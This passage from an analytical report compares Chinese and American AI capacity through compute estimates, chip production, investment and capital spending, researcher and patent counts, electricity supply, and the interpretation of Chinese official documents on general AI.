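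The precision matters because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives an H100's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones. A total of 1,590 exaflops therefore equals the computing power of 1.6 million H100s if officials counted in 16-bit and 0.8 million if they counted in 8-bit. The table also includes a forecast for 2026 by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur. The Global Times article that reports it, *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, doesn't give the precision either.

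| Total | Date | H100-equivalents if 16-bit | H100-equivalents if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 788 exaflops | June 2025 | 797,000 (the stated precision) | 399,000 |
| 1,590 exaflops | End of 2025 | 1,608,000 | 805,000 |
| 2,576.5 exaflops | 2026, forecast | 2,605,000 | 1,305,000 |

The 16-bit reading of the figure for the end of 2025 fits Zakaria's count better. Zakaria counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and the legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone come to nearly 1.4 million, well above the 8-bit reading. But the official total doubled in six months, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit would produce almost exactly that increase without any new chips. IDC's figures suggest that some of the growth was real. It had forecast 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, and the growth rate in the newer report implies a revised figure of about 1,370. Anyone who cites an official total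 should first find out which precision it uses, or give both conversions.

### Peak speed and useful work

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip could calculate if memory never slowed it down. In practice, memory often does. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed, but its memory is so fast that Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at answering users' requests. For that purpose, China's 1.5 million H20s might count as 1.5 million H100s instead of 224,000, which would raise the total from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. For training a large model, the lower figure is more accurate.

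Software problems can lower the usable total. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are about twelve years newer than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers describe them as unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Zakaria counts Huawei's 910C as 0.77 of an H100, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached about 0.6 in DeepSeek's tests of running trained models. Using the lower figure would take 109,000 H100-equivalents off the domestic total.

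Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Chinese companies often keep their Nvidia chips for training and run the finished models on Huawei's. A single total for computing power doesn't separate these uses, although a shortage of training chips limits the development of new models and a shortage of chips for running them limits how many people can use them.

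China's chips are scattered among many companies, which matters because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together over very fast connections. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Corvino argues that to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American laboratory does, which is difficult while they compete with each other. Corvino was responding to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had asked on a podcast why China couldn't put four or ten times as many weaker chips together, given its cheap energy.

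Zakaria's article is probably wrong that delays over long distances make rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training. Training needs fast connections between chips in the same cluster, but it hardly matters if an engineer in Beijing waits a tenth of a second for a reply from Johor. The training runs that the Carnegie Endowment describes also contradict the claim. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are likely to be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out.

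### What Huawei can make

China's future supply depends above all on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and only 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's error ranges. The comparison leaves out other American suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

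Memory is the main limit for now. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and China's leading producer, CXMT, has only begun to make it in quantity. Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will have a slower type, 430,000 will use up a stockpile of foreign memory and what Huawei smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use other smuggled memory. Epoch expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

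The reasons for Nvidia's lead over Huawei will change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 its memory lead should shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in speed per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so it will still have about 100 times as much computing power. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

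Huawei comes closest to matching Nvidia in how it connects chips. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but Huawei plans to link 8,192 of them in one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 chips at its highest speed. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because any of Nvidia's 72 chips can exchange data with any other at full speed, while data between distant Huawei chips has to share connections that may be congested. Huawei does not publish measurements showing how much this slows the system.

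Other forecasts also show Huawei falling further behind Nvidia. On assumptions that favour Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts its computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Both forecasts can be right, because Chinese companies could supply nearly all of China's AI chips even if the country has few of them.

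Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the chips Huawei owns at a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents. That makes the site one of China's largest for AI, but it has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Epoch worked this out largely from satellite images. As Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains, analysts measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it can remove, and used that to estimate the power supply. They checked the result against the capacities of the electrical substation and the backup generators. Coloured smears over the cooling towers show that the fans were turning, which dates the opening of each building. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and Epoch expects 141,000 in early 2028. Satellite images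 can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs from Huawei's sales. The estimate is therefore not a fully independent check on the number of chips Huawei has made.

Electricity does not seem to limit the site. Its buildings draw 170 megawatts, but a Chinese data centre with the same power as a leading American one would have only about 40 per cent as much computing capacity, because its chips are less efficient.

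### The rental rule of November 2026

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a new model to estimate that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, down from more than a third in the April count. The rented chips come to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 6 million. That is well above the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million, of which nearly a quarter is rented. The two estimates differ less on the number of rented chips, at 1.2 million and 1 million, than on the total.

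Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's estimate of their share rises to a third when it counts only chips that could train the most advanced models. Rented chips are also concentrated in very few places, with about 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants in three data centres in Johor.

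The licensing threshold for Chinese companies is about 760 H100s' worth of computing power at one data centre, far less than any frontier training run needs. But as written, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. It also exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as software that chooses the next video. An inspector would have trouble telling whether a chip is ranking videos or training a model, and the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

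ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay the compute China can use for frontier models by a little more than a month. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of the rented compute. The delay in capability is likely to be shorter than the delay in compute, since Chinese developers can learn from American models.

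Chinese companies already expect the US curbs on overseas computing to affect them. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, the Hindustan Times article reports. Large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and priority access to the best Chinese ones, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less to fall back on. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is late and may not appear until 2027, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Beijing could reduce the effect of the curbs by letting in Nvidia's H200, which Washington allows case by case but Beijing has in effect blocked. Many H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

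The rule could also make China's rented compute easier to count. The Commerce Department will learn from the licence applications who rents how much, which it had no routine way of knowing before. But tenants who don't want to appear in those applications have a reason to rent through intermediaries, and chips rented that way would be harder to find than the ones in Zakaria's list.

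## Counting money, people and research output

Besides chips, a country building AI needs companies that can pay for them and researchers who know how to use them. Money and people are easier to count than chips, because listed companies publish accounts and researchers put their names on papers. But a data series that covers most of the relevant activity in the United States may miss most of it in China.

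### Private investment

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2025, private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The numbers come from the data company Quid, which counts private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

This private investment series doesn't include companies that pay for their models out of their own revenue, as Alibaba largely does. Google and Meta are missing for the same reason, but the United States also has startups that raise large sums from investors. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than three times all private AI investment in China that year.

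A few such deals can change the ratio a lot. The growth rates in the AI Index (160 per cent for the United States and 32 per cent for China) imply that the ratio was only about 12 to 1 in 2024 and roughly doubled in 2025, even though Chinese investment also rose. The ratio is less than 6 to 1 for 2013 to 2025 as a whole, and about 110 to 1 for generative AI alone in 2025. The series is a reasonable guide to how easily an AI startup can raise private money in each country, but not to how much either country spends on AI.

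### What the Chinese state puts in

Quid also leaves out guidance funds, the Chinese state-backed investment funds that direct money to favoured industries. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

The money was hard to trace because nearly three-quarters of what the funds invest goes through other funds. A city's fund might buy into a provincial fund, which backs a technology fund, which buys a stake in a robot maker. Beraja and colleagues took the names of 1,863 government funds from two commercial databases. They used shareholder records from Tianyancha, one of the registries now closed to foreign users, to follow the money through up to four layers. This connected more than 90 per cent of the money to firms that make or sell something.

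The paper summarized in Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* counts a company as an AI firm if the business description in its registration contains a keyword such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, of which 9,623 had received guidance-fund money, though the summary gives the impression that all of them had. The keywords are broad enough to include many firms that an American investor wouldn't call AI companies, so $184 billion is probably too high for a comparison with Quid's figures.

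Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 gives $20.1 billion and lowers the ratio from 23 to about 14. This total may count some money twice, because a private fund that holds state money can also take part in a deal that Quid records.

Assuming an even spread is a bigger problem, because the funds' investment in AI has grown steadily since 2015 and the early years pull the average down. If the funds invested nearly all the money in the last ten years of the period, the average is $18.4 billion a year and the ratio falls to 9. But the data end in mid-2023, and the number of new funds had already dropped from 238 a year in 2013–2018 to 115 a year since 2019. Neither average shows what the funds did in 2025. In March of that year, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. Counting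 the whole amount as AI spending in 2025 would wrongly put the ratio below 2.

The guidance-fund figure is better evidence of how widely the state supports AI-related business than of how much money frontier developers have. Government funds are more common than private ones in poorer provinces, and they invest in firms with less of a track record. Before the investment, firms backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software as government-backed firms. Government-backed firms then increased their output faster, by around 500 per cent, but from a lower base. Critics cited in The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* point to corruption and waste in China's earlier state chip funds, although the essay argues that the strategy has since changed.

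Public spending on research is separate from guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies. In 2019 the think tank CSET provisionally estimated China's public spending on AI research for 2018, a figure Beraja and colleagues cite as up to $10 billion. They add that the spending has grown rapidly since but don't give a newer total. Updating the estimate would be difficult because China's science ministry stopped publishing the value of its key grants after 2019. For the United States, Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. China may therefore be ahead in public money, but the two figures cover different kinds of spending, and the Chinese one is an upper estimate for a single year.

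### Capital spending

Most of the money for AI now goes into data centres, and large companies pay for many of these themselves. This money is counted as capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts major American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at about $420 billion, far more than all the private investment that Quid counted.

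Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Meta's part can be checked against its own results, where Meta (2026) forecasts $135–145 billion, including repayments on some leases.

From July to September 2026, the four American companies spent over $210 billion, about 11 times as much as Alibaba and Tencent combined. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan and Tencent 81.4 billion, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. The financial site 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives Alibaba's figure as $7.53 billion, and at the same exchange rate the two Chinese companies spent $19.7 billion.

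One quarter is an unreliable basis for the ratio, though, because Tencent spent more in those three months than the 79 billion yuan it spent in all of 2025. If it had kept to its average rate for 2025, the ratio would have been 20.

| Series | United States, $ billion | China, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| Private investment, 2024, from growth rates | 109.9 | 9.4 | 12 |
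| Private investment, 2013–2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 6 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 163.6 | 1.5 | 111 |
| Private investment in 2025 plus guidance funds, averaged over 24 years | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 |
| Private investment in 2025 plus guidance funds, averaged over 10 years | 285.9 | 30.8 | 9 |
| Capital spending, July–September 2026, four American and two Chinese companies | 210 | 19.7 | 11 |

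The capital spending row leaves out ByteDance and Huawei, which aren't listed companies. It also leaves out most of the cost of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since rent is usually counted as a running cost. But it includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Spending can also rise faster than computing power. Alibaba attributed part of its 60 per cent increase in spending over the previous year to higher prices for chip components.

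Despite these faults, capital spending is the best of these series for judging how much the largest companies are building now. As a share of revenue, it can also show how much a company is investing relative to its size. Tencent and Google both put roughly 40 per cent of their revenue for the quarter into capital spending, while Alibaba put in only 19 per cent. Google spent far more than Tencent in total because its revenue, $128 billion according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, was about four times as large.

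Adding capital spending to private investment would count some money twice. If OpenAI raises a billion dollars and pays it to a cloud company that uses it to buy chips, the same billion appears in both series.

### Who counts as a Chinese researcher

Some of the best-known people in Chinese AI trained in the United States, which has raised worries that America is educating its rival's engineers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tested this concern with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

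The result is clear enough despite the small sample. If the 100 were a random draw from all such researchers, the true share who stayed would probably lie between 79 and 92 per cent. But a head count doesn't measure how much each person matters. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* mentions another prominent returnee, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

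Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports an apparently opposite trend. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists in all fields who moved from overseas to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. But this figure counts only those who moved, not everyone who could have, so it would rise even at a constant rate of return if more Chinese scientists were working abroad.

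The 87 per cent also doesn't cover people who never came. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to AI Index figures reported in ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) adds that the number fell by 80 per cent in the last year alone. Together, these figures imply that arrivals were at 55 per cent of their 2017 level a year earlier and then dropped to 11 per cent. Late or changed data could explain part of such a steep fall in one year. The series covers arrivals from every country, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers stayed at home. It is compatible with the 87 per cent, since a country can keep the researchers it has while attracting fewer new ones.

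China's share of NeurIPS researchers depends heavily on whether they are counted by where they studied or where they work. In 2019, 29 per cent of the sampled authors had taken their first degree in China and 20 per cent in the United States, but only 11 per cent worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 59 per cent at American ones. More than half of the authors with Chinese first degrees were in the United States, while almost none of those with American first degrees were in China.

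Counting researchers by nationality would give a third total. Someone who left China at age five and studied at Berkeley is American by training but may still hold a Chinese passport, and someone with a first degree from Beijing may have become an American citizen. Papers don't list nationality, so Sheehan and Zhuang use the first degree as a rough proxy for origin. An analyst needs nationality to study visas and travel bans, training to judge a country's universities, and workplace to find out who is building each country's models this year.

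China is catching up with the United States as a place where AI researchers work. Of the sampled authors at NeurIPS 2022, 28 per cent worked at Chinese institutions and 42 per cent at American ones. Nearly half had first degrees from China. These figures mix professors with company engineers and leave out anyone whose employer doesn't let them publish.

Staff numbers at the leading laboratories would be more relevant, but company totals are a poor substitute. Meta had 66,775 employees in September 2026, including people who sell advertisements and design headsets, so total headcount can't be used to compare it with DeepSeek. A useful count would cover only the people who develop models, and would apply the same rule at every company for contractors and for the engineers who keep the chips running.

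### Papers and patents

China produces more AI patents and papers than the United States. It received 97,990 AI patents in 2024, 74.2 per cent of the world total, compared with 15,920 for the United States, according to ciw.news' report on the AI Index. It also published 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers that year, compared with 7.3 per cent for the United States. The patent figures need checking before reuse because reports on the Index differ. The Next Web (2026) puts China's share at 69.7 per cent but describes the figure as patents filed. Filings and grants are different counts, since an office may grant a patent years after the filing or not grant it at all.

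Few of these documents concern frontier models. A patent on software for sorting parcels counts as much as one on a new way to train a language model. A laboratory that finds a better training method may also keep it secret instead of patenting it. South Korea has twice as many AI patents per person as China and three times as many as the United States, yet it isn't ahead of either country in frontier models. Paper counts have the same problem, since DeepSeek's R1 paper and a student's paper on recognising crop diseases each add one to China's total.

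Citations give some indication of influence. China's papers received 20.6 per cent of all AI citations and American papers 12.6 per cent, but China published more papers, and the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. American patents receive more than half of the citations in later AI patents. Patent citations favour the United States, however, because older patents have had more time to be cited and China's share of patent grants was below 20 per cent a decade ago.

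A count of notable models is a closer measure of work at the frontier. The AI Index lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, a ratio of less than 2 to 1, which is far from the ratios for investment and patents.

Research output probably still matters in the longer run. People learn to do research by writing papers, and some of them later build frontier models, as Yang did. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, and NeurIPS accepts only about a fifth of submissions, so padding can't explain the whole rise. If Chinese laboratories lost access to American models and ideas, a large domestic research community would help them continue. Patents may also reflect work on applying AI in industry, although adoption is better evidence of that. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year covered, nearly nine times as many as the United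 States.

China already had a third of the most-cited papers in 2021, yet its developers were behind when ChatGPT appeared the following year. Turning good research into a frontier model evidently also requires companies willing to pay for very large training runs, and chips to run them on.

### Electricity

People often describe China's electricity supply as its answer to the American lead in chips. The Next Web, citing the AI Index, reports that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 per cent, while decades of underinvestment in the American grid could limit new data centres. The reserve margin is the generating capacity beyond peak demand, as a share of that demand, so an 80 per cent margin means capacity of 1.8 times peak demand. That is somewhat less than the article's "twice the necessary capacity", and some of it may be wind and solar power that isn't available at the peak.

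A reserve margin helps in judging whether a country could connect many new data centres without shortages. It is a national figure, so it doesn't show whether the spare power is near the data centres or whether anyone has the chips to use it. Alibaba's plans suggest that chips are scarcer than power. In September 2026 the company announced that it would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, as reported in The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Two months later its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that it might lower its long-term targets because rules on computing power were changing around the world, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

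Spare electricity would matter much more if China could get enough chips. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, but a country with a large reserve of electricity can supply the extra power. American companies, with plenty of efficient chips, would then be held back by long waits for a grid connection.

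## Reading Chinese official documents

The Chinese government's own documents are the main public evidence of what it intends to do with AI, since counts of chips, money and researchers show only what China could do. Many of these documents are available, but most of those that would show how officials reached a decision are unpublished. Careful readers draw opposite conclusions from the same document, often because one of them relied on a translation or mistook a speech for an order.

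### The order of reading

It is best to start with the Chinese original, because translators have to choose one meaning where the original allows several. *Anquan* (安全), for example, means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In a comment on a post by fortyeridania (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the programmer Wei Dai pointed out that an English version of that year's State Council plan used "security" throughout the part on AI safety. CSET, which translates many Chinese policies, explains the word in a note to its translation of *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. It also links to archived copies of many originals, which is useful when a Chinese government site won't load from abroad.

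The issuing body is the next thing to check. Party leaders outrank the State Council, which outranks its ministries. When several bodies sign a regulation, the order of their names reflects a ranking that affects budgets and careers, as Singer and Sheehan explain. The document number can also identify the issuer. A number beginning with *Guo Fa* (国发) marks a dispatch from the State Council itself, according to Xiong in *The AI Mandate*.

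The kind of text limits what a reader can conclude from it.

| Kind of text | Example | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Law or binding regulation | Generative AI rules, July 2023 | What companies have to do |
| Plan or "opinions" | AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | What the centre wants lower officials to work on |
| Notice | Industry ministry's project call, August 2023 | Who can apply for what, and by when |
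| Readout of a leaders' meeting | Politburo, April 2023 | Which subjects the leaders want officials to notice |
| Speech | Xi Jinping in Shanghai, July 2026 | What a leader wants a particular audience to hear |
| Party newspaper commentary | *People's Daily*, June 2023 | How the Party wants people to understand a policy |
| Signed article | Gao Wen, February 2025 | What one author thinks and an editor was willing to print |

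The remaining steps involve reading other documents. Officials reuse much of their old wording, so a changed verb or a missing term can be informative. Ministries and provinces usually respond to an important central text with their own plans, so if none appear, the text has probably changed little. Finally, the reader looks for sums of money, dates and the name of an office responsible for carrying out the policy.

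### One sentence from April 2023

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, 24 senior officials headed by Xi Jinping, met to discuss the economy. The published summary, or readout, contained one sentence on AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (GovAI, 2023) translates the first part as a call to attach importance to "the development of general artificial intelligence". Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English version, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), as did the South China Morning Post in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*.

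The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous, and Heide notes that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a third possible translation. Xinhua's choice of translation carries some weight because it is a state agency. But its English version is loose, dropping the word "development", and the translator may just have used the most common English equivalent.

The sentence is important because of the Politburo's rank, and Heide found that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted the technology. But it carries less weight in this type of document. The readout covers the whole economy, and the AI sentence comes after one on electric cars and before passages on housing, local debt and the summer power supply. The AI sentence includes no sum of money, date or responsible ministry.

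Official newspapers then explained what the leaders had meant. A *People's Daily* article, quoted in both languages in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026), contrasted the term with specialised AI that can do only one kind of task. In ChinaTalk's imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's interest in AGI, the sceptic cites this article as proof that nobody meant AI that could outthink people. However, the article also calls the technology "strong AI" and says it generalises the way a person does, which sounds more like AGI. Its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks, which is roughly what the best American chatbots were starting to do that spring.

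Chinese writers mostly had ordinary uses in mind. A *People's Daily* commentary of 26 June listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and meteorology, according to The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). On the day of the Politburo meeting, a Chinese brokerage had told investors in a note that the term meant AGI, or machines that think like people. It then recommended watching smart cars, smart household appliances and smart care for the elderly.

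### What the ministry and the cities did with it

In August 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies and institutes to compete for tasks in four fields: humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces, the metaverse and *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In its task list, the ministry asks for a cluster that can grow to *not less than* 1,024 chips (不低于1024卡), so the number is a minimum. ChinaTalk's sceptic misses this, describing the target as data centres with "just 1,024 GPUs by 2025" and dismissing it as negligible next to American clusters.

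The minimum is still low. The list also requires total computing power above 500 petaflops, and training chips that each reach at least 500 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 1,024 chips provide 512 petaflops, so the two cluster targets appear to describe the same machine. About 506 H100s would provide the required 500 petaflops, which is less than the American rule on rented chips now lets a Chinese company use at one data centre without a licence. A ministry that wanted to build a machine to surpass human beings would more likely have asked for tens of thousands of chips.

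Other targets on the same list were ambitious. The ministry wanted China's language models to reach the world's advanced level in both Chinese and English by 2025, and it wanted a model with a trillion parameters that could handle text, images and sound. It also wanted applications in cars, robots, factories and hospitals. Reading the whole list, rather than the chip target alone, shows that the ministry wanted to catch up with the best existing models and put them to work.

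Little in the call suggests a large central budget. In the notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), MIIT allows in principle at most three winners in each direction and gives shortlisted applicants two years. It asks the bodies that recommend applicants, such as local authorities and state-owned companies, to increase their support with policies, funding and resources.

The city of Beijing had moved faster. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Heide reports, the city government published a set of measures and a partnership plan for general AI. One document calls the need for computing power "urgent". The city wanted to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre, give priority to teams training large models, and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine organisations would share data. The city also supported research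 on reasoning, agents and aligning models with human intentions.

Heide concluded that Chinese policy had clearly shifted towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing, and that American export controls were already hindering it. Others have drawn stronger or weaker conclusions from the same city measures. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes them as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, and cites a passage on exploring new paths to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Chan finds that the measures hardly differ from other support for AI.

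Heide's conclusion is the safest of the three because it holds under any translation. Officials had evidently turned their attention to large, general models, whatever they expected these to become. But Heide was writing soon after the documents came out and could not know whether the new vocabulary would last. Two years later, it had faded in central texts of the same kind. In its economic readout of 25 April 2025, relayed by Xinhua, the Politburo called for faster work on "AI Plus", the programme to spread AI through the economy. The industry ministry's next big call, described in *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), was for AI that would help industry modernise. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Shanghai still used the earlier term in a call for projects in April 2025.

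### Whether the 2017 plan already meant AGI

The translation dispute goes back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng* once, in a phrase about data-driven mathematical models and theories. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the usual doubts about translating the term as AGI are mistaken, and conclude that both countries "are talking the same endgame". They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the AI researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that they use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

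CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research* also cites the plan's phrase "first mover advantage" (先发优势) as support. CSET takes the phrase to imply a lead that keeps growing, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. But that is CSET's inference, and the phrase can have a weaker meaning. For example, a company can have a first-mover advantage in online shopping simply because it signed up customers early.

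Chan, by contrast, thinks the term seems to mean something closer to general-purpose AI in the few Chinese official texts where it appears. Chinese scholars do not agree on a meaning either. Yan Hongxiu, who has written about the word "general" in the term, distinguishes AI that is not confined to one field from AI that resembles human intelligence. Liu Yongmou finds that technical writers do not define the term consistently and that promoters exaggerate.

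Hannas and Chang have the better evidence on what the term can mean and often does mean. But that evidence doesn't show that the State Council had adopted AGI as a goal in 2017. The term names a single research topic in a long plan, which shows only that somebody wanted the topic funded.

Sceptics can also go too far, because at least some state support was going to AGI in a strong sense before ChatGPT existed. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with backing from the city and the science ministry, to work on agents with core human cognitive abilities, according to Jamestown Foundation. Readers have to work out what AGI means in each text, and company executives are often clearer about this than officials. In an autumn 2025 speech that Chan quotes, Alibaba's chief executive described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and expected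 superintelligence to follow it.

### The AI Plus opinions and the Five-Year Plan

On 26 August 2025 the government published the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). Its document number, *Guo Fa* 2025 No. 11, identifies it as a State Council dispatch, addressed to every province and ministry. "Opinions" are instructions to officials about priorities and do not bind companies as a regulation does.

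The most important part of the Chinese original is its targets, which call for AI agents and new smart devices to have a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an intelligent economy and society by 2035. These targets concern use, and none requires a model to reach a given level of ability. They are also hard to check, because the sentence doesn't specify whether the 70 per cent refers to people, companies or devices.

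Chan notes that the opinions do not refer directly to AGI. Jamestown Foundation argues that the State Council had in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, pointing to its support for agents and for large models in science. The opinions do contain these passages, including one that calls for faster scientific discoveries "from 0 to 1", meaning original breakthroughs, but "applied AGI" is Jamestown's label. An argument that depends on a word missing from the original needs other evidence that the drafters had the concept in mind.

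The follow-up shows that officials took the AI Plus opinions seriously. In July 2025, a month before the opinions came out, Singer and Sheehan had described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry without assigned duties. A plan for the energy sector soon followed the opinions, covering uses such as predictive maintenance and dangerous work in coal mines (summarised in CSET 2025). In January 2026 MIIT (2026) published opinions on manufacturing signed by eight bodies, with the industry ministry listed first, the internet regulator second and the planning commission third. The manufacturing opinions aim, among other things, to select 1,000 companies as examples for others.

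Local targets can be ambitious without being informative. Chongqing's AI Plus plan of December 2025 aims for a penetration rate of 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent by 2027. The city may be unusually well prepared. Its officials may also have set high targets because they are rarely punished for promising more than the central government asked for, especially when nobody has settled how to measure the result.

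The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, ranks higher than the AI Plus opinions and covers far more than AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) examined its technology chapters. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in a phrase about exploring paths for its development (探索通用人工智能发展路径), after a list that includes agents and robots. Paul Triolo translated the term as "artificial general intelligence", while Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose AI" and contrasted it with the American idea of AGI.

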